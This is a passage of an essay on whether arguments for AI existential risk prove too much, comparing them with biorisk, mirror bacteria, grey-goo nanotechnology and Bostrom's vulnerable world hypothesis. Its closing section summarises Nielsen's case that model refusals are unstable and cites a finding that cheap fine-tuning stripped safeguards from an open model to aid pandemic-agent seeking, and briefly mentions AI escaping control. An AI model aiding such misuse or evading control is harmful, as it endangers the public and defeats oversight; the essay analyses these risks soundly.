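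Thorstad, who also wrote a series of posts called "Exaggerating the Risks", thinks that estimates of biological risk are inflated. In *Epistemics* he asked who would want to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had written that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought biological weapons to cause extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar claim. Thorstad showed that this was a mistake by quoting a book by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, the cult's leader expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and build a new society with them, and the cult's doctors talked about rebuilding medicine from scratch.

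Thorstad thinks that many groups would like to kill most of humanity, but that capable groups that want to kill everyone are extremely rare. He adds that the task is much harder for a group that wants to survive. If a bunker, an island or a vaccine would protect its members, other people could probably protect themselves the same way, and the pandemic wouldn't kill everyone.

He is right about Aum, but people could cause extinction without wanting to, for example through a laboratory accident. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that a government might develop an extreme weapon as a deterrent, without wanting to use it. A cult that planned to survive in a bunker could also be wrong about how well the bunker works. Defenders of the concern add that many specialists who dismiss it are talking about the next few years, while the defenders worry about what people will be able to do in several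 decades. This answers a claim that the danger is far off, but not Thorstad's point about how hard it would be to reach everyone.

*People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* makes the same point, arguing that isolated survivors make extinction unlikely. The post accepts that engineered diseases could cause major global catastrophes. It recommends shifting attention from biotechnology to dangers it still considers existential, including AI and nanotechnology. Max More ranked the three technologies similarly in 2000, but this post gives a reason.

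People who work on the worst biological dangers have also become more hopeful about defence. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* points out that if a pathogen attacks human bodies, anyone who avoids physical contact with it is safe. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie proposed that governments stockpile enough equipment to protect their whole populations from airborne infection. If each set cost $10 and lasted 20 years, the stockpile would cost 50 cents per person per year, or about $170 million a year for a country of 340 million people. He put American spending on missile defence at about $10 billion.

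This equipment helps only if governments buy it before they need it. The world failed to contain the virus that causes Covid-19, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) warns that far more lethal and transmissible pathogens exist. But several isolated Pacific island nations kept the Covid-19 virus out for more than a year. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach people like them, or leave too few survivors elsewhere for humanity to continue.

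### Extinction and collapse without recovery

A pathogen could cause extinction without killing everyone. *Decomposing biological risks* describes a pandemic that spreads so fast that it reduces humanity below its minimum viable population, the smallest number of people who could keep the species going. The last survivors would then die out for other reasons. This makes extinction somewhat easier, but the pandemic would still have to kill nearly everyone nearly everywhere.

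It would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never recovered. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mostly use "existential risk" to mean total extinction, though their 1 in 10,000 figure also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. Bunkers and remote islands are good evidence against extinction but much weaker evidence against collapse, because a few thousand islanders could keep the species alive without being able to run a power station.

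Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse still has to explain why it would be permanent. If a pandemic killed 98 per cent of people, the 160 million survivors would still have the world's tools, books and farmland. Nobody has seen a society try to recover from a worldwide loss on that scale, so we can't be confident either way. But an ordinary pandemic eventually runs out of people to infect, and the survivors can start rebuilding. Rebuilding would be much harder if the organism stayed in the environment and kept killing people, animals and crops.

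### Mirror life

The most specific recent argument that biotechnology could do irreversible harm concerns such an organism. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. It doesn't exist and could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once. But scientists might one day build a mirror bacterium.

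Some scientists wanted to make mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were one of their strongest candidates.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had previously had creating such bacteria as a long-term goal. The group estimated that the ability to make them was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances.

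The immune system relies heavily on the shapes of molecules to recognise microbes. Immune cells normally cut up a foreign protein to examine it, but in experiments mirror proteins resisted being cut up and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that a mirror bacterium could evade many of the defences of humans, other animals and plants. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply until it killed its host. It wouldn't need to be adapted to a particular host, so it could infect an unusually wide range of species.

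The same mismatch would protect it outdoors, because the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues compare it to an invasive species with few natural predators. It could spread through soil and water, travel with the animals it infected, and expose people to infection repeatedly.

If they are right, most of the reasons for doubting that a pandemic could be existential become weaker. Distance protects remote communities from an infected traveller, but not from a microbe that lives in the local soil. The trade-off between deadliness and spread is weaker for an organism that can live without a host. Protective equipment would still keep the microbe out of people's lungs, but the crops and livestock they depend on could also become infected.

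Adamala and colleagues also explain why they expect defences to fail. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that depended on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other people could build a version without it. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world, where the bacteria would keep spreading and evolving.

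The article "cannot rule out" lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". It doesn't predict human extinction or estimate its probability. But it describes global and irreversible harm, which was missing from the case for permanent collapse after an ordinary pandemic.

### Doubts about mirror life and the official response

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror organism would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the available nutrients. According to KZ24's Russian-language news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), British government science advisers have said that mirror molecules might help a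 bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

Adamala and colleagues respond to both doubts. They think many environments, including the inside of the body, contain enough nutrients that have no handedness, and that a bacterium the immune system ignores might not need any special means of infection. These answers are plausible, but they concern whether the bacterium could grow at all, not how fast it would grow or how many species it would kill.

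*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* was written a week after the warning by a non-biologist who had looked into mirror life before and doubted that it could be a global catastrophic or existential risk. The author credits the scientists' technical report with supplying the missing details of how mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe, but remained somewhat skeptical, as the title indicates.

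Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, get past natural biological barriers with potentially catastrophic results, according to KZ24.

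The US government went further in July 2026, when it published a policy prohibiting several categories of dangerous biological research. A footnote extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms, as Wain-Hobson reported in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). ("GOF" stands for "gain of function", research that gives a pathogen new abilities.) The policy is national, and in October *The Straits Times* was still calling for global rules.

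RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls for early action in *Mirror Life* (2026) because containment could become impossible once a viable mirror organism exists. Governments usually watch a technology develop and manage the harms as they appear, which is roughly what NIH did with recombinant DNA, but RAND thinks this would fail for mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that some scientists may go ahead anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risks.

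These decisions show that officials take the danger seriously, but they don't show that it is likely. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would bring few benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways, so a ban would sacrifice little and can be sensible even if the danger is improbable. They asked for no new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. One co-author said in Stanford's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) that he worried about adding to fear of biotechnology as a whole, and that he saw no future for bioengineering unless building entire cells became routine.

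The claim that powerful biotechnology is an existential risk is therefore not obviously absurd. A critic could still argue that mirror bacteria would starve, or that ordinary pandemics would always leave enough survivors to rebuild, but the critic would have to prove those claims about biology.

The mirror-life case doesn't support the power argument either. Most of the scientists behind the warning say they were sceptical at first. They already knew that biology was powerful and that laboratories have accidents, but this hadn't persuaded them. They changed their minds after working out how one kind of organism could escape immune systems and predators, and why no countermeasure could reach everywhere it spread. To be as persuasive, an argument about AI would need to explain how an AI system could do irreversible harm and why defences would fail.

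## What happened to the existential-risk argument about nanotechnology?

The existential-risk argument about nanotechnology followed almost the same steps as the power argument about AI. Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA by working with it, but nobody has ever had a machine of the kind people feared in nanotechnology, so for decades that argument rested only on calculation. The man who first made it later dismissed its most famous version as obsolete.

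### Assemblers and grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exactly the right positions to bond. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably copy itself, so one might become trillions within days.

Drexler hoped that assemblers would bring pollution-free manufacturing, near-immortality and the colonisation of the solar system, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). But the same abilities frightened him. He wrote that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

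Drexler's book contains every step of the power argument. He warned that replicators could end humanity by consuming everything people live on, and he thought that somebody would inevitably develop assemblers. He doubted that anyone could stop dangerous replicators without preparation, since people already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. The book also named "thinking machines" alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth, so the pairing of AI with nanotechnology is older than Joy's essay.

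Drexler's version of step (1) improved on the bare one by naming a mechanism, so other people could calculate whether it would work.

### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

Joy's essay prompted Robert Freitas to write *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), in which he calculated how quickly replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves and examined what would slow them down. Many of his numbers are worrying, even though he worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and might have been expected to reassure people.

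Robert Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing held it back, its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours. By comparison, the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and each kind can eat only certain foods.

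Distance would slow the replicators down. If they drifted at the speed of the wind, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. So distance gives some protection against a laboratory leak but almost none against a well-equipped attacker. The need for sulphur might slow the replicators further. The designs Freitas had to work with used much more of it than living things contain, and collecting enough could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

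Heat was the limit Freitas stressed most. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machinery would release waste heat, and he used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The last doubling of the population of machines would do most of the damage, releasing roughly 5 × 10^23 joules, or 100 megajoules for each of the 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter on Earth.

The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer planet radiates faster. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10^16 watts more. Dividing the heat by that rate gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months (Freitas says 20). Replicators that worked faster would warm the planet more, and satellites would detect them sooner.

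This calculation limits how fast replicators could finish without being detected, but it doesn't show that they couldn't finish. Freitas's figures imply that they could complete the last doubling in about 12 days if the Earth's surface rose to the boiling point of water. The limit also depends on the estimate of waste heat. Drexler thought that a thousandth as much might be possible in theory, and the last doubling would then take about 14 hours at 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency.

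Replicators might avoid detection by working slowly, but then they would need many years. New plant growth might also replace what they consumed if the yearly amount stayed below a threshold somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter.

The airborne case leaves much less time. Freitas imagined replicators that floated in the air, built themselves mainly from carbon dioxide and water vapour, and ran on sunlight. They would block 1 per cent of the sun's light after 1.85 days, about when instruments of the time could have detected them, and all of it about three and a half hours later. He hoped that better dust monitors could detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours at the growth rate he assumed.

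Freitas proposed a defensive fleet of nanorobots that could not copy themselves. A million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of them, and together the nanorobots would spread a net fine enough to filter the whole atmosphere in about a day. Somebody would have to build and position this fleet in advance, and it is as far beyond present engineering as the replicators it is meant to catch. Freitas concluded that early detection would leave time for an effective defence, but he assumed that the defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'.

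His paper therefore does not refute step (1), and it makes step (3) depend on preparation. He thought such replicators were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, and a long-term research programme on defences.

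### From accidents to weapons

Drexler had meanwhile changed his view of how molecular manufacturing should work. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. They could use a nanofactory, a machine perhaps the size of a desktop computer, in which conveyors and fixed arms assemble small parts into larger ones under computer control. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, so production could still grow exponentially. But it would stay where its owner put it and run on chemicals the owner supplied.

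The paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), announced that this kind of manufacturing could be "inherently safe", but repeated that runaway replicators were physically possible. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and complained that it had drawn attention away from strategic competition between countries.

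This was a strong answer to the fear of accidents because the safer design was also simpler and more efficient, so manufacturers would have chosen it to save money even without regulation. But it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous replicator on purpose. Phoenix himself thought somebody would probably try eventually, according to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by Open Philanthropy, an American funder that also pays for work on AI risk.

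Phoenix and Drexler were now more worried about weapons. Drexler had claimed in *Nanosystems* (1992) that molecular manufacturing systems could double their own capacity in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A one-kilogram factory that doubled 30 times at that rate would become about a million tonnes of factories in three and a half days, if its owner could find the materials and power. The first country to do this could build more weapons than all its rivals before they had time to respond. This warning is also a reason to develop the technology, and Drexler wrote in 2003 that failing to do so would amount to unilateral disarmament.

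The new danger is more plausible than grey goo, since governments have always wanted weapons and nobody has an obvious use for a machine that consumes forests. But it is less clearly existential. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium. These could start wars or make them much worse, but people have recovered from terrible wars. A defender of the existential-risk argument has to add that one of these wars would kill everyone, or that the winner would set up a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

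### Could anyone build an assembler?

All of these scenarios assume that somebody can make the machines. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this was impossible. He agreed with Drexler that nanotechnology would bring enormous benefits, but believed that talk of its dangers threatened public support for the field. The two men argued in four letters, which Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

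Smalley had earlier raised the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, they would be too bulky to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, also carry out precise chemistry without fingers.

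Smalley used that comparison to pose a dilemma. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on something like them could not make anything unstable in water. His examples included steel, copper and silicon crystals. If the machine worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler chose the option without water, arguing that mechanical arms could prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

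Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. Drexler had calculations but no working device, and the decade of scrutiny he said "Nanosystems" had survived is no substitute for one. Smalley gave good reasons to expect great difficulty, but he also claimed that Drexler, by failing to supply a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea was impossible. That doesn't follow, because an engineer can think something is possible without yet knowing how to build it.

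The water-based half of Smalley's dilemma is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because a replicator doesn't need to make steel to be dangerous. Smalley said that a water-based replicator would have many vulnerabilities and limitations, and could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". A mirror bacterium would be water-based and make only more of itself, and the scientists who warned about it think that could be enough to make it dangerous.

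Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had recently read 30 essays about nanotechnology by Texas school pupils, and nearly half of the pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

Official bodies soon examined the question, but not thoroughly. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, mostly covered more immediate matters, such as the health effects of nanoparticles. It reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that molecular assemblers were possible, and no interest from industry or mainstream science in developing them. Open Philanthropy later noted that only two pages of the report discussed the idea. Those pages cited the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and one Harvard chemist's opinion.

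The US Congress asked for a review, and a National Research Council committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 to consider whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable forecast. It said that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, or the range of reactions they could carry out. It recommended experiments to check the theory, and Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quoted that recommendation with approval. Drexler, who had co-founded the institute, had been asking for an independent review for years.

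Neither report refuted the argument, though both are easily mistaken for refutations. The British report looked briefly at assemblers and found no evidence for them, and the American report concluded that the question was open.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2015 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for what Drexler's nanofactories would do, as it considered whether to spend money on the problem. The review was what the funder calls a shallow investigation, based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and two physicists who were more sceptical. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who wrote it, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler.

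Most of the people he interviewed found it plausible that some form of the technology could work in principle, but they disagreed about when. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take less than ten years, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The others expected it to take longer. Richard Jones, one of the physicists, thought it was completely unclear how engineers would get from soft, water-based machines to the hard, dry ones in Drexler's designs, though he couldn't rule it out.

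Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". It considered weapons a greater concern than grey goo, and was highly uncertain whether grey goo was feasible or whether anyone would want to make it. It also thought policy research might be premature until scientists agreed on whether the technology could work. The people it interviewed believed that anyone who watched the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. That is a good reason to wait, because a funder that expects a warning can spend its money elsewhere in the meantime.

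The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reasoned similarly. Its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says that the risks might be significant and that few people are working on them, but that low investment in the technology makes the problem less urgent.

Investment in building a nanofactory was low. Open Philanthropy found that the US government had budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but that no one was making a focused effort to build a nanofactory. The Foresight Institute, the largest of the small non-profits it listed as working on the subject, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013.

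Nine years later the field looked much the same. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) described the technology as still in its early stages, largely confined to specialised uses and lacking a unified discipline. They complained that old and speculative papers dominated the literature. Their survey doesn't cover laboratory work from 2025 and 2026, but it shows that 38 years after *Engines of Creation* the field had no clear path to the machines in the book.

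### Which step failed?

Nobody refuted step (1). If the threshold is a self-copying machine that can live off the natural environment, Freitas's calculations suggest that such a machine could destroy the biosphere unless people had prepared for it. Smalley's objection was to step (2). He argued that nobody would ever reach the threshold, which doesn't show that the machine would be safe if someone built it.

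The nanofactory design dealt with part of step (3) by removing the main reason to expect an accident, and it seems to have led Drexler to stop treating grey goo as the central danger. But it can't explain why so few people worry about nanotechnology now, because Drexler warned of a different danger instead, and hardly anyone took up that concern either.

Step (2) explains more. Both Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours took the possible harm seriously but gave it a low priority because the technology was distant, or because few people were trying to build it. This judgement about timing could change, for example if a laboratory demonstrated a small device that reliably builds copies of its own parts. Some people who worry about AI also expect advanced AI systems to do the missing engineering. If they are right, a forecast about nanotechnology would depend on a forecast about AI.

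Some of the decline in concern may have had little to do with evidence, since people can drop a subject out of embarrassment even if the danger is real. Smalley wanted to protect his field's reputation, and one of Open Philanthropy's contacts reported that researchers on responsible innovation remembered the episode as a warning against dwelling on the distant future.

This history gives critics of AI-risk arguments some support. Drexler was confident that assemblers were coming because of his calculations about what physics allows and his belief that competition would drive their development. Nearly four decades later, no one had built one. Anyone who believes step (2) about AI for the same kind of reason should therefore be less sure of it. Critics can add that Drexler himself gave up the most feared scenario after thinking harder about how engineers would actually build things.

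The critic can't use nanotechnology as a case where the conclusion turned out to be false. Nanotech replicators have never existed, so the lack of a grey goo disaster isn't evidence about how dangerous they would be. Recombinant DNA is a better example of a false conclusion, because biologists made it.

A defender can reply that people who worry about AI did examine nanotechnology and set it aside for reasons that don't apply to AI. Nanotechnology had no working prototype, no agreed way to build one and little funding. AI systems already exist, researchers can measure their progress, and companies are spending enormous sums to improve them. I think this reply succeeds, but it relies on facts about investment and progress that are not part of the power argument.

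The defender also has to account for the nanofactory, which shows that a frightening technology may have a design that is both safer and cheaper. Drexler's factories could be safe because customers would want the products, not the machines, so nobody would lose anything if the machines couldn't act on their own. Whether AI has an equivalent depends on how much of its value comes from letting it act without supervision.

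## Can one accept the conclusion for every powerful technology?

To show that the power argument proves too much, a critic needs a technology for which its conclusion is false, and neither biotechnology nor molecular nanotechnology is clearly such a technology. A defender can therefore accept the conclusion the critic presents as absurd, and hold that AI is an existential risk and so is any other technology that becomes powerful enough while it remains doubtful that we can control it.

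Eden's report for policymakers, *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), took this position. An American think tank had recently called prominent people who worried about AI "fear-mongering luddites", and Eden wanted to show that the subject deserved a serious debate. He concluded that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of *any* powerful technology", and that AI would not be the first existential threat if it became one. Governments restrict nuclear materials by treaty, and biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA, so he saw nothing strange in asking AI researchers to take precautions too.

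Critics compare AI with other technologies to dismiss the worry about AI, while Eden uses the comparison to defend that worry. But his examples are awkward precedents for controlling AI. Treaties can limit nuclear weapons because the bombs need scarce materials, and an open letter he quotes points out that autonomous weapons don't need such materials. He also says that the Asilomar safety measures "proved effective", but the feared harm still didn't occur after NIH relaxed its rules. The examples show that people can agree to be careful, but are weaker evidence that being careful would be enough.

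Eden doesn't keep to the comparison, either. He writes elsewhere in the report that a superintelligence might wipe out a city with no more hesitation than people feel about an anthill in the path of a motorway, and that controlling agents more intelligent than their makers looks difficult and perhaps impossible. Neither worry applies to uranium. Eden can consistently treat AI as one dangerous technology among many while holding that it also has distinctive dangers, but most of what is frightening in his report comes from those distinctive dangers.

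### Bostrom's urn

The most careful general argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

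His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and he could not have persuaded them to stop looking without telling them what they might find. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have carried on. Nor could it have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people, a few hundred would have been willing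 to.

This is a better argument than the bare power argument because it explains how the disaster would happen. It also shows that the risk depends on more than destructive power. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one successful team would be enough to cause the disaster.

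He thinks a technology could also be a black ball without making mass destruction easy. A new weapon might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. Millions of people might each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm might be catastrophic, as it would be if global warming were several times worse than it is. Or an experiment might accidentally destroy everything.

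The accident is more plausible than it sounds. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and certainly no more than 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

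He treats the technologies in the power argument much alike, listing biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and AI together as inventions that might one day give states a reason to strike first.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

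1. States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
2. No institution can reliably solve global problems that require cooperation, particularly when countries think their security is at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

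The hypothesis is therefore about what will happen if development continues and the world stays roughly as it is now. Even if it is true, civilisation could survive, because people might change one of the three features in time. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's hypothesis is also mostly not about existential risk. He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people, which would make it the worst catastrophe in recorded history, but humanity could still recover. He names a stronger version about existential catastrophe, but he doesn't need it. He asks whether the danger could justify drastic changes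 in policing and world government, and 1.2 billion deaths would be enough to raise that question. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis as he states it without accepting that any technology is an existential risk.

The power argument also differs from Bostrom's hypothesis in that it concludes that a particular technology is an existential risk. The hypothesis is only that the urn contains at least one black ball. You can believe that without believing that AI is a black ball, just as you can be sure that somebody will win a lottery without expecting to win it yourself. So even the best general argument doesn't support the conclusion for every powerful technology, or for any particular one.

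The urn analogy also doesn't show how likely a black ball is. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls, none of them black, and that before the first draw they thought every possible proportion of black balls, from none to all, equally likely. By a standard rule of probability that goes back to Laplace, the chance that the next 1,000 balls are all safe is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly a half. But the calculation uses no information about technology, so it would give the same answer for soup recipes. After 1,000 harmless soups, there would be an even chance that at least one of the next 1,000 destroys civilisation. This absurd result comes from the starting assumption, which treats every recipe being deadly as no less likely than none being deadly. Bostrom doesn't make this calculation or give any probability. But anyone who wants a probability needs facts about particular technologies, which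 the power argument also lacked.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, takes the hypothesis seriously in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* and offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, but he objects to the metaphor. He points out that luck is notoriously hard to prove, and that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process. He also argues that the premise "technological development continues" is ambiguous, since it could describe many different futures depending on what people choose to develop, and that the hypothesis therefore doesn't strictly follow from it.

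He would rather find the black balls in advance and leave them where they are. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, showing which ones depend on which others and where the dangers are. He compares the task to repairing a car. Someone who knows nothing about cars might despair at the tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which ones tend to fail.

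Bostrom had already partly done this. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but admits that this makes no sense if nobody can predict any ball's colour. He therefore suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them. That is more realistic, but it weakens the general argument, because people who can feel the textures no longer have to treat all powerful technologies the same way. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did what Ćirković recommends by identifying the danger before anyone could build the organism.

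A map would still have Szilard's problem. To mark a technology as deadly, somebody has to work out why it is deadly, and publishing the reason may help people who want to use it to do harm. Mirror bacteria were a fairly easy case, because the scientists thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. But people could make and use a weapon like the one in Bostrom's example, built from glass and a battery, as soon as the map was published.

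Bostrom's general remedies are much more intrusive policing and much stronger global government. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones while software looks for suspicious activity. He concedes that such a system could help a despot stay in power forever, and he doesn't conclude that it would be worth having. But he thinks milder measures would leave much of the risk. Halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation, for example, might reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent.

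That surprising estimate comes from simple arithmetic. Nobody knows how many willing people a future disaster would require, so Bostrom suggests treating each factor of ten as about equally likely, with one to ten people as likely as ten to a hundred, and so on. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and there are 3.9 factors of ten between one and 8,000. Reducing the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents only the disasters that need more than 4,000, which account for 0.3 of the 3.9, or about 8 per cent of the risk. Most of the risk comes from technologies that far fewer people could use to cause a disaster.

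Ćirković worries that the policing could make matters worse, because he thinks totalitarian rule and totalitarian ideas create many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though he also cites scholars on the morbid side of totalitarian movements. If he is right, Bostrom's remedy would reduce the risk only if it prevented more attacks than it provoked.

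### Nielsen on power and control

The scientist Michael Nielsen applies the general argument to AI in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. He treats this as Bostrom's hypothesis, though Bostrom's threshold was 15 per cent.

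Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. Developers could align the system to refuse, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because armies, open-source programmers and people who value unrestricted knowledge will all want different limits, and some will want none. Removing the limits can also be cheap. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. He also thinks it is easier to build a system that understands nature as well as possible than one that must refuse the right requests as well, because nature is a fixed target and people keep disagreeing about what the system should refuse.

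Nielsen concludes that the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. In the terms of the power argument, control can fail in step (3) even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. He goes further and argues that alignment research may be counterproductive. It makes AI systems easier to sell, so companies develop them faster, and it doesn't stop people from using what the systems discover. He doesn't deny that a superintelligence might escape human control, but he thinks the attention to that possibility has misled people who find it implausible into dismissing existential risk altogether.

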